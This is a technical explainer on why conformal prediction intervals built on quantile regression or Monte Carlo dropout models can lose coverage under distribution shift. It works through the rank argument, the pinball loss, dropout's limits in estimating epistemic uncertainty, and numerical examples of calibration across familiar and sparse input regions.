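# Why conformal prediction intervals built on quantile or dropout models can lose coverage under distribution shift

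## What does a conformal prediction interval promise?

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a range of values that contains the true outcome with a frequency the user picks in advance, say 90% of the time. It works with any predictive model and requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, set out the mathematics. Machine learning researchers have since adopted the method widely, because most of their models return only a number, or a number with an error bar that has no guarantee. Conformal prediction's guarantee is proven, and the proof assumes almost nothing about the data except that new data resemble the old.

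*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who wants to give a new patient a range, instead of a single figure, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The input $x$ holds the patient's age, family history and symptoms, and the outcome $y$ is the fall in blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A model $\hat f$, fitted on past patients, returns a prediction $\hat f(x)$, and the doctor must decide how wide to make the range around it.

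### The recipe

The most common version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It has four steps.

1. Split the past data in two and fit the model $\hat f$ on one part, the training set.
2. The other part, with $n$ data points, is the calibration set. For each of its points compute a score, here the absolute error $S_i = |Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$.
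3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest (the brackets mean "round up"). This number is the threshold, $\hat q$.
4. For a new input $x$, return the interval from $\hat f(x) - \hat q$ to $\hat f(x) + \hat q$.

Suppose the doctor has 99 calibration patients and tolerates a miss rate of 10%, so $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $(1-\alpha)(n+1) = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for the new patient, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. Every other patient's interval is also the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

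The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new patient, and it matters a good deal when there is little data. With nine calibration patients, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors. With eight, it would be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which does not exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets the threshold to infinity in this case, so the interval is the whole number line. That interval is useless, but eight errors cannot support a finite 90% interval without further assumptions.

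The score (in full, the nonconformity score) can be any function that grows as an outcome fits the model's prediction worse, and absolute error is only one choice. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from estimated lower and upper quantiles of the outcome and moves both outward or inward by the same constant. The interval's width can differ from patient to patient because the gap between the estimated quantiles can.

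### Why the guarantee holds for any model

The proof assumes that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though the draws are not independent, so exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than the usual one of independent and identically distributed data. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) points out that time series often violate exchangeability because successive observations depend on one another.

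If the new patient's outcome were already known, we could score that patient along with the 99 calibration patients, giving 100 scores. The model saw none of these patients during fitting, so it acts as a fixed function that treats all 100 alike, and if the patients are exchangeable, so are their scores. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100.

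The interval contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below the new score, which puts it among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. The chance of this is 90%.

The same count works for any $n$ and $\alpha$, with the rounding pushing coverage up a little. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the result with both bounds:

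$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound survives ties; the upper one needs them to be absent or broken at random.

The argument holds even if the model is poor. Suppose a model predicts no change in blood pressure for every patient. Its errors are then the sizes of the patients' actual changes. If the 90th smallest is 19 mmHg, each patient's interval runs from a rise of 19 mmHg to a fall of 19 mmHg. Such intervals contain the true change 90% of the time but are too wide to be useful. A poor model therefore widens the intervals without changing their coverage. The argument does require that the calibration patients not be used to fit the model. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so a threshold taken from training errors would tend to be too low.

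The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but each clinic has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, the coverage resulting from a single calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration points and $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage. With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a clinic's intervals could cover 87% or 93% of its future patients even if nothing has gone wrong. With 999 points, the standard deviation falls to about one percentage point. When an experiment reports 88% coverage against a 90% target, the gap may therefore be due to the choice of calibration set.

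### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage, which is the share of all test points whose true value falls inside the interval. But a patient cares about the chance that the interval is right for someone with her age, history and symptoms. This is conditional coverage, the probability of coverage at a given input.

Marginal coverage can differ greatly from coverage within a particular group. Barber and colleagues note that a method with 95% marginal coverage could have 0% coverage for patients under 25, if higher coverage for older patients compensates. For example, if under-25s are 4% of patients, 0% coverage for them and 99% for everyone else averages to about 95%. Intervals of constant width can cause a milder version of this problem, because plus or minus 6 mmHg is too wide for patients who respond predictably and too narrow for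 those who don't.

When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage with as few assumptions as conformal prediction makes. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues extended the result. Any method that achieves conditional coverage for every possible data distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at essentially every input that has no probability mass of its own.

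In outline, the proof given by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any exact input $x$ and any outcome $y$, even an absurd one such as a fall of 500 mmHg. We alter the population so that, with some tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a draw returns exactly this patient with this outcome. The chance that a sample of $n$ patients includes such a draw is at most $n\varepsilon$, so samples from the two populations are almost always indistinguishable. The original population put zero probability on the exact input $x$, so in the altered population everyone with that input has the outcome $y$. A method with guaranteed conditional coverage must therefore include $y$ in its interval at $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Because the samples are almost always indistinguishable, the same must hold in the original population. Since $y$ was arbitrary, each value on the number line must be in the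 interval with at least that probability.

A method that protects against the hidden spike everywhere must give uninformative intervals even for smooth, well-behaved data.

Some weaker goals are easier to reach than others. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that no method can do essentially better than raising the overall level to 99.5%, which makes the intervals very wide. Coverage within each of a few groups fixed in advance is much easier to achieve, because one can compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration points. Researchers can also get conditional coverage in the limit of large samples if they assume that the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the input. Each of these approaches needs either enough data near the inputs in question or an assumption about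 what happens there.

### Two reasons for being unsure

An interval may need to be wide for two different reasons, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates with a coin. Someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin only a few times does not know how often it lands heads, but could find out by tossing it more. Even someone who knows the coin is fair, however, cannot predict the next toss.

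The unpredictability that remains in the single toss is aleatoric uncertainty, commonly called noise. It is the spread in the outcome that would be left even if we knew the true relation between input and outcome. The doubt about the coin's bias is epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace epistemic uncertainty to two sources. There may be too little data to identify the best model of the chosen type, or the type may be wrong, as when a straight line is used to model a curved relation. More data of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

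Epistemic uncertainty is an estimate of the model error, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the true function at a given input. The analyst cannot see this error, and it can be large even where the estimated uncertainty is small.

The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes of data points that become perfectly separable once a second measurement is available, so what looked like noise was missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention that depends on the type of model and the chosen inputs. For a fixed set of inputs, the distinction still matters, because one uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Integrating Uncertainty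 Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, give a medical case in which a group that is rare in the study may have a narrower range of outcomes than a common one. The noise in the rare group is then low, but the model has little data to learn from. If interval width depended only on noise, the intervals would be narrowest for the patients the model knows least about.

### When new data stop resembling the old

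Exchangeability can fail in more than one way, and the differences matter for what an interval can be expected to survive.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome at each input stays the same. Suppose the clinic's interval of plus or minus 6 mmHg covers 98% of its younger patients and 66% of its older ones, and three quarters of the calibration patients were young. Marginal coverage is then the promised 90%. If the clinic moves to a district where three quarters of the patients are old, coverage drops to 74%. Patients of each age respond as before, but the threshold was calibrated on a population with more young patients, whose outcomes are easier to predict.

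Angelopoulos and colleagues note that conditional coverage implies coverage under every covariate shift, because an interval that covers 90% of outcomes at every input still covers 90% when the mix of inputs changes. But the impossibility result means that no distribution-free method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage.

A conditional shift is a change in the outcome's distribution at a given input. If the manufacturer alters the drug, a 50-year-old with the same history and symptoms as last year's patients may now see half the effect. Even perfect conditional coverage under the old drug doesn't guarantee coverage under the new one, because outcomes no longer occur at the same rates.

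Extrapolation means prediction at inputs outside the range of the training data. Suppose the trial enrolled people between 40 and 70, and the next patient is 85. This can be seen as an extreme covariate shift in which the calibration set, which normally comes from the same trial, contains nobody near her age. Her outcome may be no noisier than anyone else's, but the epistemic uncertainty is larger, and the model error probably is too.

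With the absolute error as the score, she gets the same plus or minus 6 mmHg as everybody else, because the threshold does not depend on how far her input lies from the data. Scores built on quantile or dropout models let the width vary, but only as much as the model's own estimate of spread does. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) reports that standard conformal intervals are often misleadingly narrow where training data are scarce, even when marginal coverage holds. Schweizer and colleagues argue that CQR can lose coverage under shift because it does not model epistemic uncertainty, but broken exchangeability is an obvious rival explanation for that loss.

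## Which kind of uncertainty do quantile and dropout models measure?

Quantile models estimate the noise in the outcomes, not epistemic uncertainty. Dropout networks are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but their estimates can be a poor guide to the model error.

### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome at an input. Quantile regression estimates the value below which a chosen share $\tau$ of the outcomes falls. For patients with input $x$, the 95% quantile is the fall in blood pressure that 95% of such patients do not exceed. A model learns this value by minimising the pinball loss, which for an outcome $y$ and a prediction $q$ is

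$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, each mmHg adds 0.95 to the loss when the prediction is too low and 0.05 when it is too high. Minimizing this loss therefore raises the prediction until few outcomes lie above it.

It stops exactly at the quantile. Let $F(q)$ be the share of outcomes at $x$ that lie at or below $q$, and raise $q$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The outcomes above $q$, a share of $1-F(q)$, each become cheaper by $\tau\delta$. The rest each become dearer by $(1-\tau)\delta$. The average loss therefore changes by

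$$\delta\,\big[(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau(1-F(q))\big]=\delta\,\big[F(q)-\tau\big].$$

Raising $q$ lowers the loss as long as $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it afterwards, so the minimum is where $F(q)=\tau$.

Fitting one quantile curve at 5% and another at 95% gives a band that should contain 90% of the outcomes at each input. The band's width estimates how much outcomes vary among patients with the same age, history and symptoms. With more data, a well-specified model's band approaches the true quantiles, so its width approaches the true spread of outcomes, whereas epistemic uncertainty would shrink towards zero. With little data, the two curves may lie far from the true quantiles, but the band includes no margin for that error. Refitting the model on other samples of patients would show how much the curves move, but a single fit does not.

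Scarce data can make the band narrower. If the training set contains one 85-year-old and the model is flexible enough to treat her separately, both curves pass through her outcome, because the pinball loss on a single outcome is zero when the prediction equals it, whatever $\tau$ is. The band then has zero width at the age where the model has the least evidence. Smoothing across neighbouring ages usually prevents this, but then the width at 85 depends mostly on data from younger patients.

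The band's width beyond the training range depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts patients by thresholds, such as whether they are older than 62, and predicts from the training outcomes in the final group, called a leaf. If the oldest patient in the trial was 70, an 85-year-old or a 100-year-old who is otherwise identical to that patient ends up in the same leaf and gets the same band. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets and lists tree-based intervals that stay the same in this way as one of three mechanisms of failure.

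Neural networks extrapolate differently. Most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so each quantile curve becomes a straight line far enough from the data. The gap between the two lines can grow or shrink, and the lines can cross. If outcomes became less variable between 40 and 70, the band might keep narrowing beyond 70. Networks built from tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, eventually give a band of constant width. Training does not directly influence the band's behavior beyond the data, because the pinball loss counts only errors at training inputs.

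### How CQR uses the band

An estimated band has no coverage guarantee, even on data like the training data. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that bands from neural networks can contain far too few outcomes. Their remedy, CQR, measures on the calibration set how far each outcome lies outside the band:

$$S_i=\max(\ell_i-Y_i,\; Y_i-u_i),$$

where the band for calibration point $i$ runs from $\ell_i=\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i)$ up to $u_i=\hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)$.

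If the band for a patient runs from 4 to 20 mmHg, an outcome of 23 has a score of 3. An outcome of 12 lies 8 mmHg inside the nearer edge and has a score of −8. The threshold $\hat q$ is the same quantile of the scores as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and the interval for a new input is

$$\big[\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-\hat q,\;\; \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)+\hat q\big].$$

A threshold of 2 would turn the band from 4 to 20 into an interval from 2 to 22. If the original bands are too wide, the threshold is negative and the intervals shrink. The rank argument also applies to these scores.

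CQR is useful because it adapts the width of its intervals to the noise. Romano and colleagues simulated data whose spread varied strongly with the input and aimed for 90% coverage. Intervals based on the absolute error had a constant width of 2.91, while CQR intervals averaged 1.99, and both covered about 91% of the test points. But the test points came from the same simulation as the training data, so this result doesn't show how CQR performs on unfamiliar inputs.

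### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was developed to prevent overfitting. It switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the units are active when the network makes predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. The user runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the variation between the outputs estimates model uncertainty. This procedure, called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, needs no extra training, and the paper found that as few as ten passes gave a reasonable estimate.

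The variation between passes is only part of the uncertainty about a new outcome. Suppose that in pass $t$ the network returns both a mean $\mu_t(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2(x)$, and let $\bar\mu(x)$ be the average of the means. The total variance is then

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_t^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\mu_t(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

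Gal and Ghahramani's version uses one constant noise term for all inputs. *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes two later variants. One adds the variance output so the noise can differ between inputs, and the other estimates a constant noise level from errors on held-out data.

Some users take only the second term, which can make the interval far too narrow. Suppose the dropout passes for a patient have a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, and outcomes among patients like her have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. If both figures are right and the errors are normally distributed, the total standard deviation is about 5.1 mmHg. A nominal 90% interval based on the passes alone extends 1.6 mmHg either way and covers her outcome only about a quarter of the time. Wang et al. report an average coverage of 48% for raw dropout intervals on bearing data, though leaving out the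 noise may not be the only cause of such low coverage.

Dropout and quantile models therefore have different weaknesses. Schweizer and colleagues follow the usual classification, in which quantile regression captures aleatoric uncertainty and MC dropout captures mainly epistemic uncertainty. A dropout network with no noise output leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Although dropout does estimate epistemic uncertainty, its intervals can still fail under shift, because whether they widen on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well the variation between forward passes tracks the model's error.

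### The Bayesian case for dropout

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about a model's parameters with the posterior, a probability distribution over their possible values given the data. Computing the posterior exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so variational inference approximates it with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training can be interpreted as variational inference, where each distribution in the family comes from randomly deleting a network's units. The posterior being approximated is that of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model built from probability distributions over functions.

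Gal and Ghahramani also tested how dropout behaves beyond the data. They trained networks on the earlier part of a record of about 200 atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict the rest of the record and beyond. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle correctly. At a point far past the data, a ReLU network with dropout switched off for prediction gave a senseless value with high confidence. The same network with MC dropout also gave a poor value, but with a large spread around it. With tanh units, the spread stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this difference to the units, since each type corresponds to a different Gaussian process.

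On ten standard regression datasets, dropout also gave the observed outcomes a higher average log-likelihood than two rival approximations. This measure is higher when predictions are accurate and their spreads are sensible. But the test sets were random or fixed portions of the same datasets, and the constant noise level was tuned on validation data. A well-chosen constant can produce good scores on familiar inputs even if the dropout term adds little, so the carbon dioxide experiment is more relevant evidence for extrapolation.

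### More data need not reduce the spread

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not, and *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes this to the fixed dropout rate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer formalised the objection as a short lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every data point a thousand times leaves the average unchanged, so the best weights are unchanged too. Dropout also still randomly deletes units at the same rate, so the network's predictions have the same spread.

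Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes a fixed weight penalty. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty should be inversely proportional to the number of data points, so a user who followed it would not get exactly the same network after copying the data. However, the deletion rate would still be the same, and the variation it causes need not vanish.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a very simple case. Their network has $K$ units and no input, and it only has to learn the average $\bar y$ of a set of outcomes. Its output is the sum of the weights of the units that remain switched on. If dropout switches off each unit with probability $r$, training by squared error leads to the variance

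$$\operatorname{Var}[f]=\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}.$$

Neither the number of data points nor their noise appears in this formula. The user chooses $K$ and $r$, so the data affect the variance only through their average. With 500 units and outcomes averaging 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.199 at 50%. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the prediction on two datasets. At the 20% rate, the measured variances differed little (0.058 and 0.076), even though one dataset had ten times the noise of the other.

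Because of the $\bar y^2$ term, adding 100 to every outcome would make the standard deviation of the passes in this network eleven times as large, even though it wouldn't change how well the data determine the average. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar scaling in networks with several layers. In another test, they trained a multilayer network on noisy outcomes with a constant average. When the last layer had an adjustable constant, training set that constant to the average and the network's weights to zero, so the spread disappeared.

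Users can tune the dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and two colleagues propose learning the rate by gradient methods along with the weights, and they report better-calibrated uncertainty in large models. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference. Tuning the rate also controls the overall scale of the spread more directly than it controls where the spread is large.

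### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose the trial enrolled patients aged 40 to 50 and 60 to 70, but nobody in between. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low in both groups and higher at 55. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLUs cannot produce this pattern.

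The proof is short. Before the ReLU acts, each hidden unit $i$ computes a linear function $a_i(x)$ of the input, plus a constant. Dropout randomly removes the unit's output weight $w_i$, independently of the others. The variance of the output is therefore a sum,

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max\big(0,a_i(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[b],$$

where $b$ is the constant in the output layer. Along any line through the input space, each term in the sum is zero up to some point and a rising parabola from there on, or the mirror image of this, or constant. All of these shapes are convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so the variance at 55 cannot exceed the larger of the variances at 45 and 65. The result holds for any weights, so no better training method can avoid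 it. It assumes that dropout leaves the inputs themselves alone, as is common practice.

Convexity allows the variance to grow outward from the data, so the theorem is compatible with the large spread that Gal and Ghahramani saw beyond the carbon dioxide record. The theorem concerns gaps inside the data. To test whether the network or dropout was at fault, Foong and colleagues ran a far more accurate but computationally demanding sampling method on a one-hidden-layer network of the same kind. With this method, uncertainty was clearly larger between two clusters than at the clusters. With dropout, uncertainty was no larger in the gap than near the data.

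In principle, the theorem's limit doesn't apply to deeper networks, because a dropout network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance on a bounded region. When Foong and colleagues trained networks directly to match a variance curve with a hump in the middle, the two-layer network succeeded, while the one-layer network gave an almost constant variance. But ordinary training doesn't fit the network to a chosen variance curve, and they found that similar failures can persist in deeper networks.

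### Later assessments

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested networks with two hidden layers, the depth at which the theorem no longer applies. It used 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle, to compare dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network fitted by sampling. The uncertainty of the two Bayesian models grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's spread stayed nearly constant across the whole range. In a two-dimensional test with a circular hole in the training data, dropout again gave a constant variance, despite large errors in the hole. In some cases the spread was smaller away from the data than near it.

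Pooling the outputs of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, gave a spread that did grow in the gap, because the networks agreed only where they had training data. The pooled model is in effect an ensemble and requires several training runs.

The study used toy problems and small networks, with 32 units per layer and a single dropout rate of 15% in the one-dimensional tests. The carbon dioxide networks were larger, with 1,024 hidden units and four or five layers, and this difference may explain some of the disagreement about extrapolation. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting dropout outright would need more experiments.

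Gillis and Trappenberg similarly conclude in their survey that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same data well, and dropout samples only variations on one of them. They add that the dropout rate controls both the strength of the protection against overfitting and the size of the reported uncertainty, and the best rate for one may be wrong for the other. Dropout remains in wide use because it takes little computation. Its spread may sometimes grow on unfamiliar inputs, but a user cannot assume that it will.

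### Conformal intervals from dropout networks

One way to put a dropout network inside a conformal method is to divide each error by the standard deviation $s(x)$ of the passes:

$$S_i=\frac{|Y_i-\bar\mu(X_i)|}{s(X_i)},\qquad \text{interval: } \bar\mu(x)\pm \hat q\,s(x).$$

With a threshold of 6, a patient whose passes have a standard deviation of 1 mmHg gets an interval of plus or minus 6 mmHg, and a patient with 2 mmHg gets plus or minus 12 mmHg. If $s(x)$ rises with the model error, the intervals are wider where the errors are larger. If $s(x)$ is nearly constant, as in the tests by Djupskås and colleagues, every patient gets nearly the same width, and the method differs little from using the absolute error.

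The published regression algorithm for Monte Carlo-Conformal Prediction (MC-CP) differs from this family, although Schweizer and colleagues place it there. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2024) describes an algorithm that starts from a network that outputs quantiles and uses the CQR score. For a new input, the algorithm runs the network repeatedly with dropout on, stopping early once the variance settles, and widens the resulting quantile band by the usual constant. The paper reports the variance between passes alongside the interval, but the algorithm does not use it to calculate the width. The width therefore comes from estimated quantiles, as in CQR, and mostly describes noise.

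In the published steps, dropout appears only for new inputs. The rank argument holds only if the calibration scores and the new score come from the same procedure, so the exact guarantee requires running the calibration inputs through dropout in the same way.

*Augmenting post-hoc explanations for predictive process monitoring with uncertainty quantification* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2024) introduced conformalized Monte Carlo dropout for forecasting business processes. This method takes its band from the dropout outputs. As Schweizer and colleagues describe it, the method finds the highest-density interval, the narrowest interval containing a set share of the outputs, and extends both ends by the same constant, which comes from the calibration set. The band can be lopsided when the outputs are, unlike a band built from the scaled error.

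Calibration preserves less of the dropout signal when it adds a constant to the interval's width than when it multiplies the width by a constant. Suppose the highest-density band is 2 mmHg wide for a familiar patient and 4 mmHg wide for an unfamiliar one. If calibration adds 5 mmHg at each end, mostly to make up for noise that the band leaves out, the final intervals are 12 and 14 mmHg wide. The network's spread doubled, but the interval grew by only a sixth. Scaling the error by the network's spread would have doubled the interval's width, which could make the interval better or worse.

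*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) avoids both operations. It takes lower and upper quantiles of the dropout distribution and moves them further into the tails, or back towards the middle, until the intervals reach the desired coverage on the calibration set. This keeps the distribution's shape, but the intervals can't extend beyond the dropout samples. If the samples leave out noise, even an interval from the smallest sample to the largest may miss too many calibration outcomes.

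## Why does calibration not supply the missing model uncertainty?

A quantile model leaves out epistemic uncertainty, and a dropout network may estimate it badly. Calibration compensates for this on average over the calibration population, because it sets the threshold from the fitted model's errors on patients outside its training data, whatever the cause of those errors. It fails at individual inputs because familiar and unfamiliar inputs share a single threshold.

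### What a score contains

Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, take the absolute-error score apart. Let the outcome be $Y=f(X)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true function and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero at every input. The model error at an input $x$ is $d(x)=f(x)-\hat f(x)$, so the score is

$$S=|Y-\hat f(X)|=|\varepsilon+d(X)|.$$

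The score is the size of the model error and the noise added together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If a calibration patient's blood pressure falls by 6 mmHg more than predicted, the difference may be all noise, all model error, or a 10 mmHg model error partly offset by 4 mmHg of noise in the other direction.

We cannot tell from one patient's score whether the error comes from noise or from $d(x)$. We could tell from a large group of patients with identical inputs, because averaging their errors would cancel the noise and leave $d(x)$. But with continuous inputs hardly any two patients match, and calibration only sorts errors by size rather than averaging them at each input. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that calibrating a trained classifier is meant to correct the gap between predicted and true probabilities, but gives a decision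 maker no information about how large that gap may be for a given case.

### One threshold for a mixture of inputs

At each input the scores have their own distribution,

$$F_x(t)=P\big(|\varepsilon+d(x)|\le t \;\big|\; X=x\big).$$

This is also the conditional coverage at $x$ of an interval that extends $t$ either side of the prediction. The calibration set pools scores from many inputs, so their overall distribution is a mixture,

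$$F(t)=\int F_x(t)\,dP_X(x),$$

where $P_X$ describes how often each input occurs in the calibration population. With a large calibration set, the threshold is close to the value $q$ at which $F(q)=1-\alpha$. The conditional coverages $F_x(q)$ therefore average 90% over the calibration inputs, but any one of them can be far from 90%. An input that rarely occurs in calibration has little weight in the average, however badly the model does there.

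Sale and colleagues consider three cases. In the first, the noise distribution and the model error are the same at every input, so all the $F_x$ are identical. Their average then equals each $F_x$, so the intervals have 90% coverage at every input, and their common width is right for every patient.

If the model error is constant but the noise varies, a single interval width cannot suit every input. The usual fix is to divide each score by an estimate of the noise's standard deviation. Sale and colleagues argue that the scaled scores then have distributions of the same shape across inputs, so the intervals follow the noise. This holds exactly only if the constant model error is zero, because this division also scales the model error, and the scaled error is largest where the noise is smallest.

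Suppose a model predicts 4 mmHg too low for everyone, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg for half the patients and 8 mmHg for the rest. If the analyst knows both standard deviations exactly and scales the intervals by them, the 90% threshold is about 2.88, which gives intervals of plus or minus 5.8 and 23 mmHg. The intervals still cover 81% of outcomes in the low-noise half and 99% in the other.

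In general, both the noise and the model error vary. Sale and colleagues point out that the two then affect the threshold only through the same integral, so they cannot be separated from it. The score itself must contain some estimate of the model error for the intervals to widen where that error is large.

### A familiar region and a sparse one

A small example shows how much coverage this can cost. The noise is standard normal everywhere. In a familiar region, where the model had plenty of training data, its error is 0. In a sparse region its error is 3. Familiar inputs make up 95% of the calibration set, which is large enough for sampling variation to be negligible, and the target coverage is 90%. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the threshold $q$ solves

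$$0.95\,\big[2\Phi(q)-1\big]+0.05\,\big[\Phi(q-3)-\Phi(-q-3)\big]=0.90.$$

The solution is about 1.88. Coverage is then 94% in the familiar region and 13% in the sparse one, and the weighted average is the guaranteed 90%. If 60% of the inputs are sparse once the model is in use, overall coverage falls to $0.4\times 94\%+0.6\times 13\%$, or about 46%. This is a pure covariate shift, since the outcomes at each input have the same distribution as before.

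Model error did affect the calibration threshold, which would have been 1.64 with no error anywhere. The sparse region's large scores raised it by 0.24, but that increase applies to every input. It is unnecessary in the familiar region and far too small in the sparse region, where 90% coverage would take an interval of plus or minus 4.28. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) uses the term "calibration-induced epistemic uncertainty" for the part of an interval's uncertainty that comes from calibrating on dissimilar points while the model stays fixed.

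If the error in the sparse region were 30 instead of 3, the threshold would rise only slightly, to 1.94. Sparse points are 5% of the calibration set and the tolerated miss rate is 10%, so the intervals can miss every sparse point and still reach 90% coverage by covering 94.7% of the familiar points.

The threshold is much more sensitive to how many sparse points the calibration set contains. Keeping the error at 3 gives these results:

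| Sparse share of calibration set | Threshold | Coverage, familiar region | Coverage, sparse region | Overall coverage when 60% of new inputs are sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 90% | 9% | 41% |
| 5% | 1.88 | 94% | 13% | 46% |
| 20% | 3.02 | 99.8% | 51% | 70% |
| 60% | 3.97 | over 99.9% | 83% | 90% |

Without any points from the sparse region, the model has to extrapolate there, and the calibration scores do not reflect its error of 3. If the calibration set has the same mix of points as the new inputs, marginal coverage returns to 90% with the same flawed model. However, the interval becomes more than twice as wide for every input, and its coverage in the sparse region is still too low.

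### Why CQR's constant behaves in the same way

CQR can have the same problem, even though it starts from a band whose width varies. Suppose a quantile model estimates the spread of outcomes perfectly in both regions, but places both of its curves 3 too low in the sparse one. Each band extends 1.64 either side of its centre, so an outcome's CQR score is its distance from the centre minus 1.64. Subtracting 1.64 from every distance keeps the scores in the same order, so the threshold also falls by 1.64, from 1.88 to 0.24. CQR then widens the band by 0.24 at each end, which gives the same intervals as before and 13% coverage in the sparse region.

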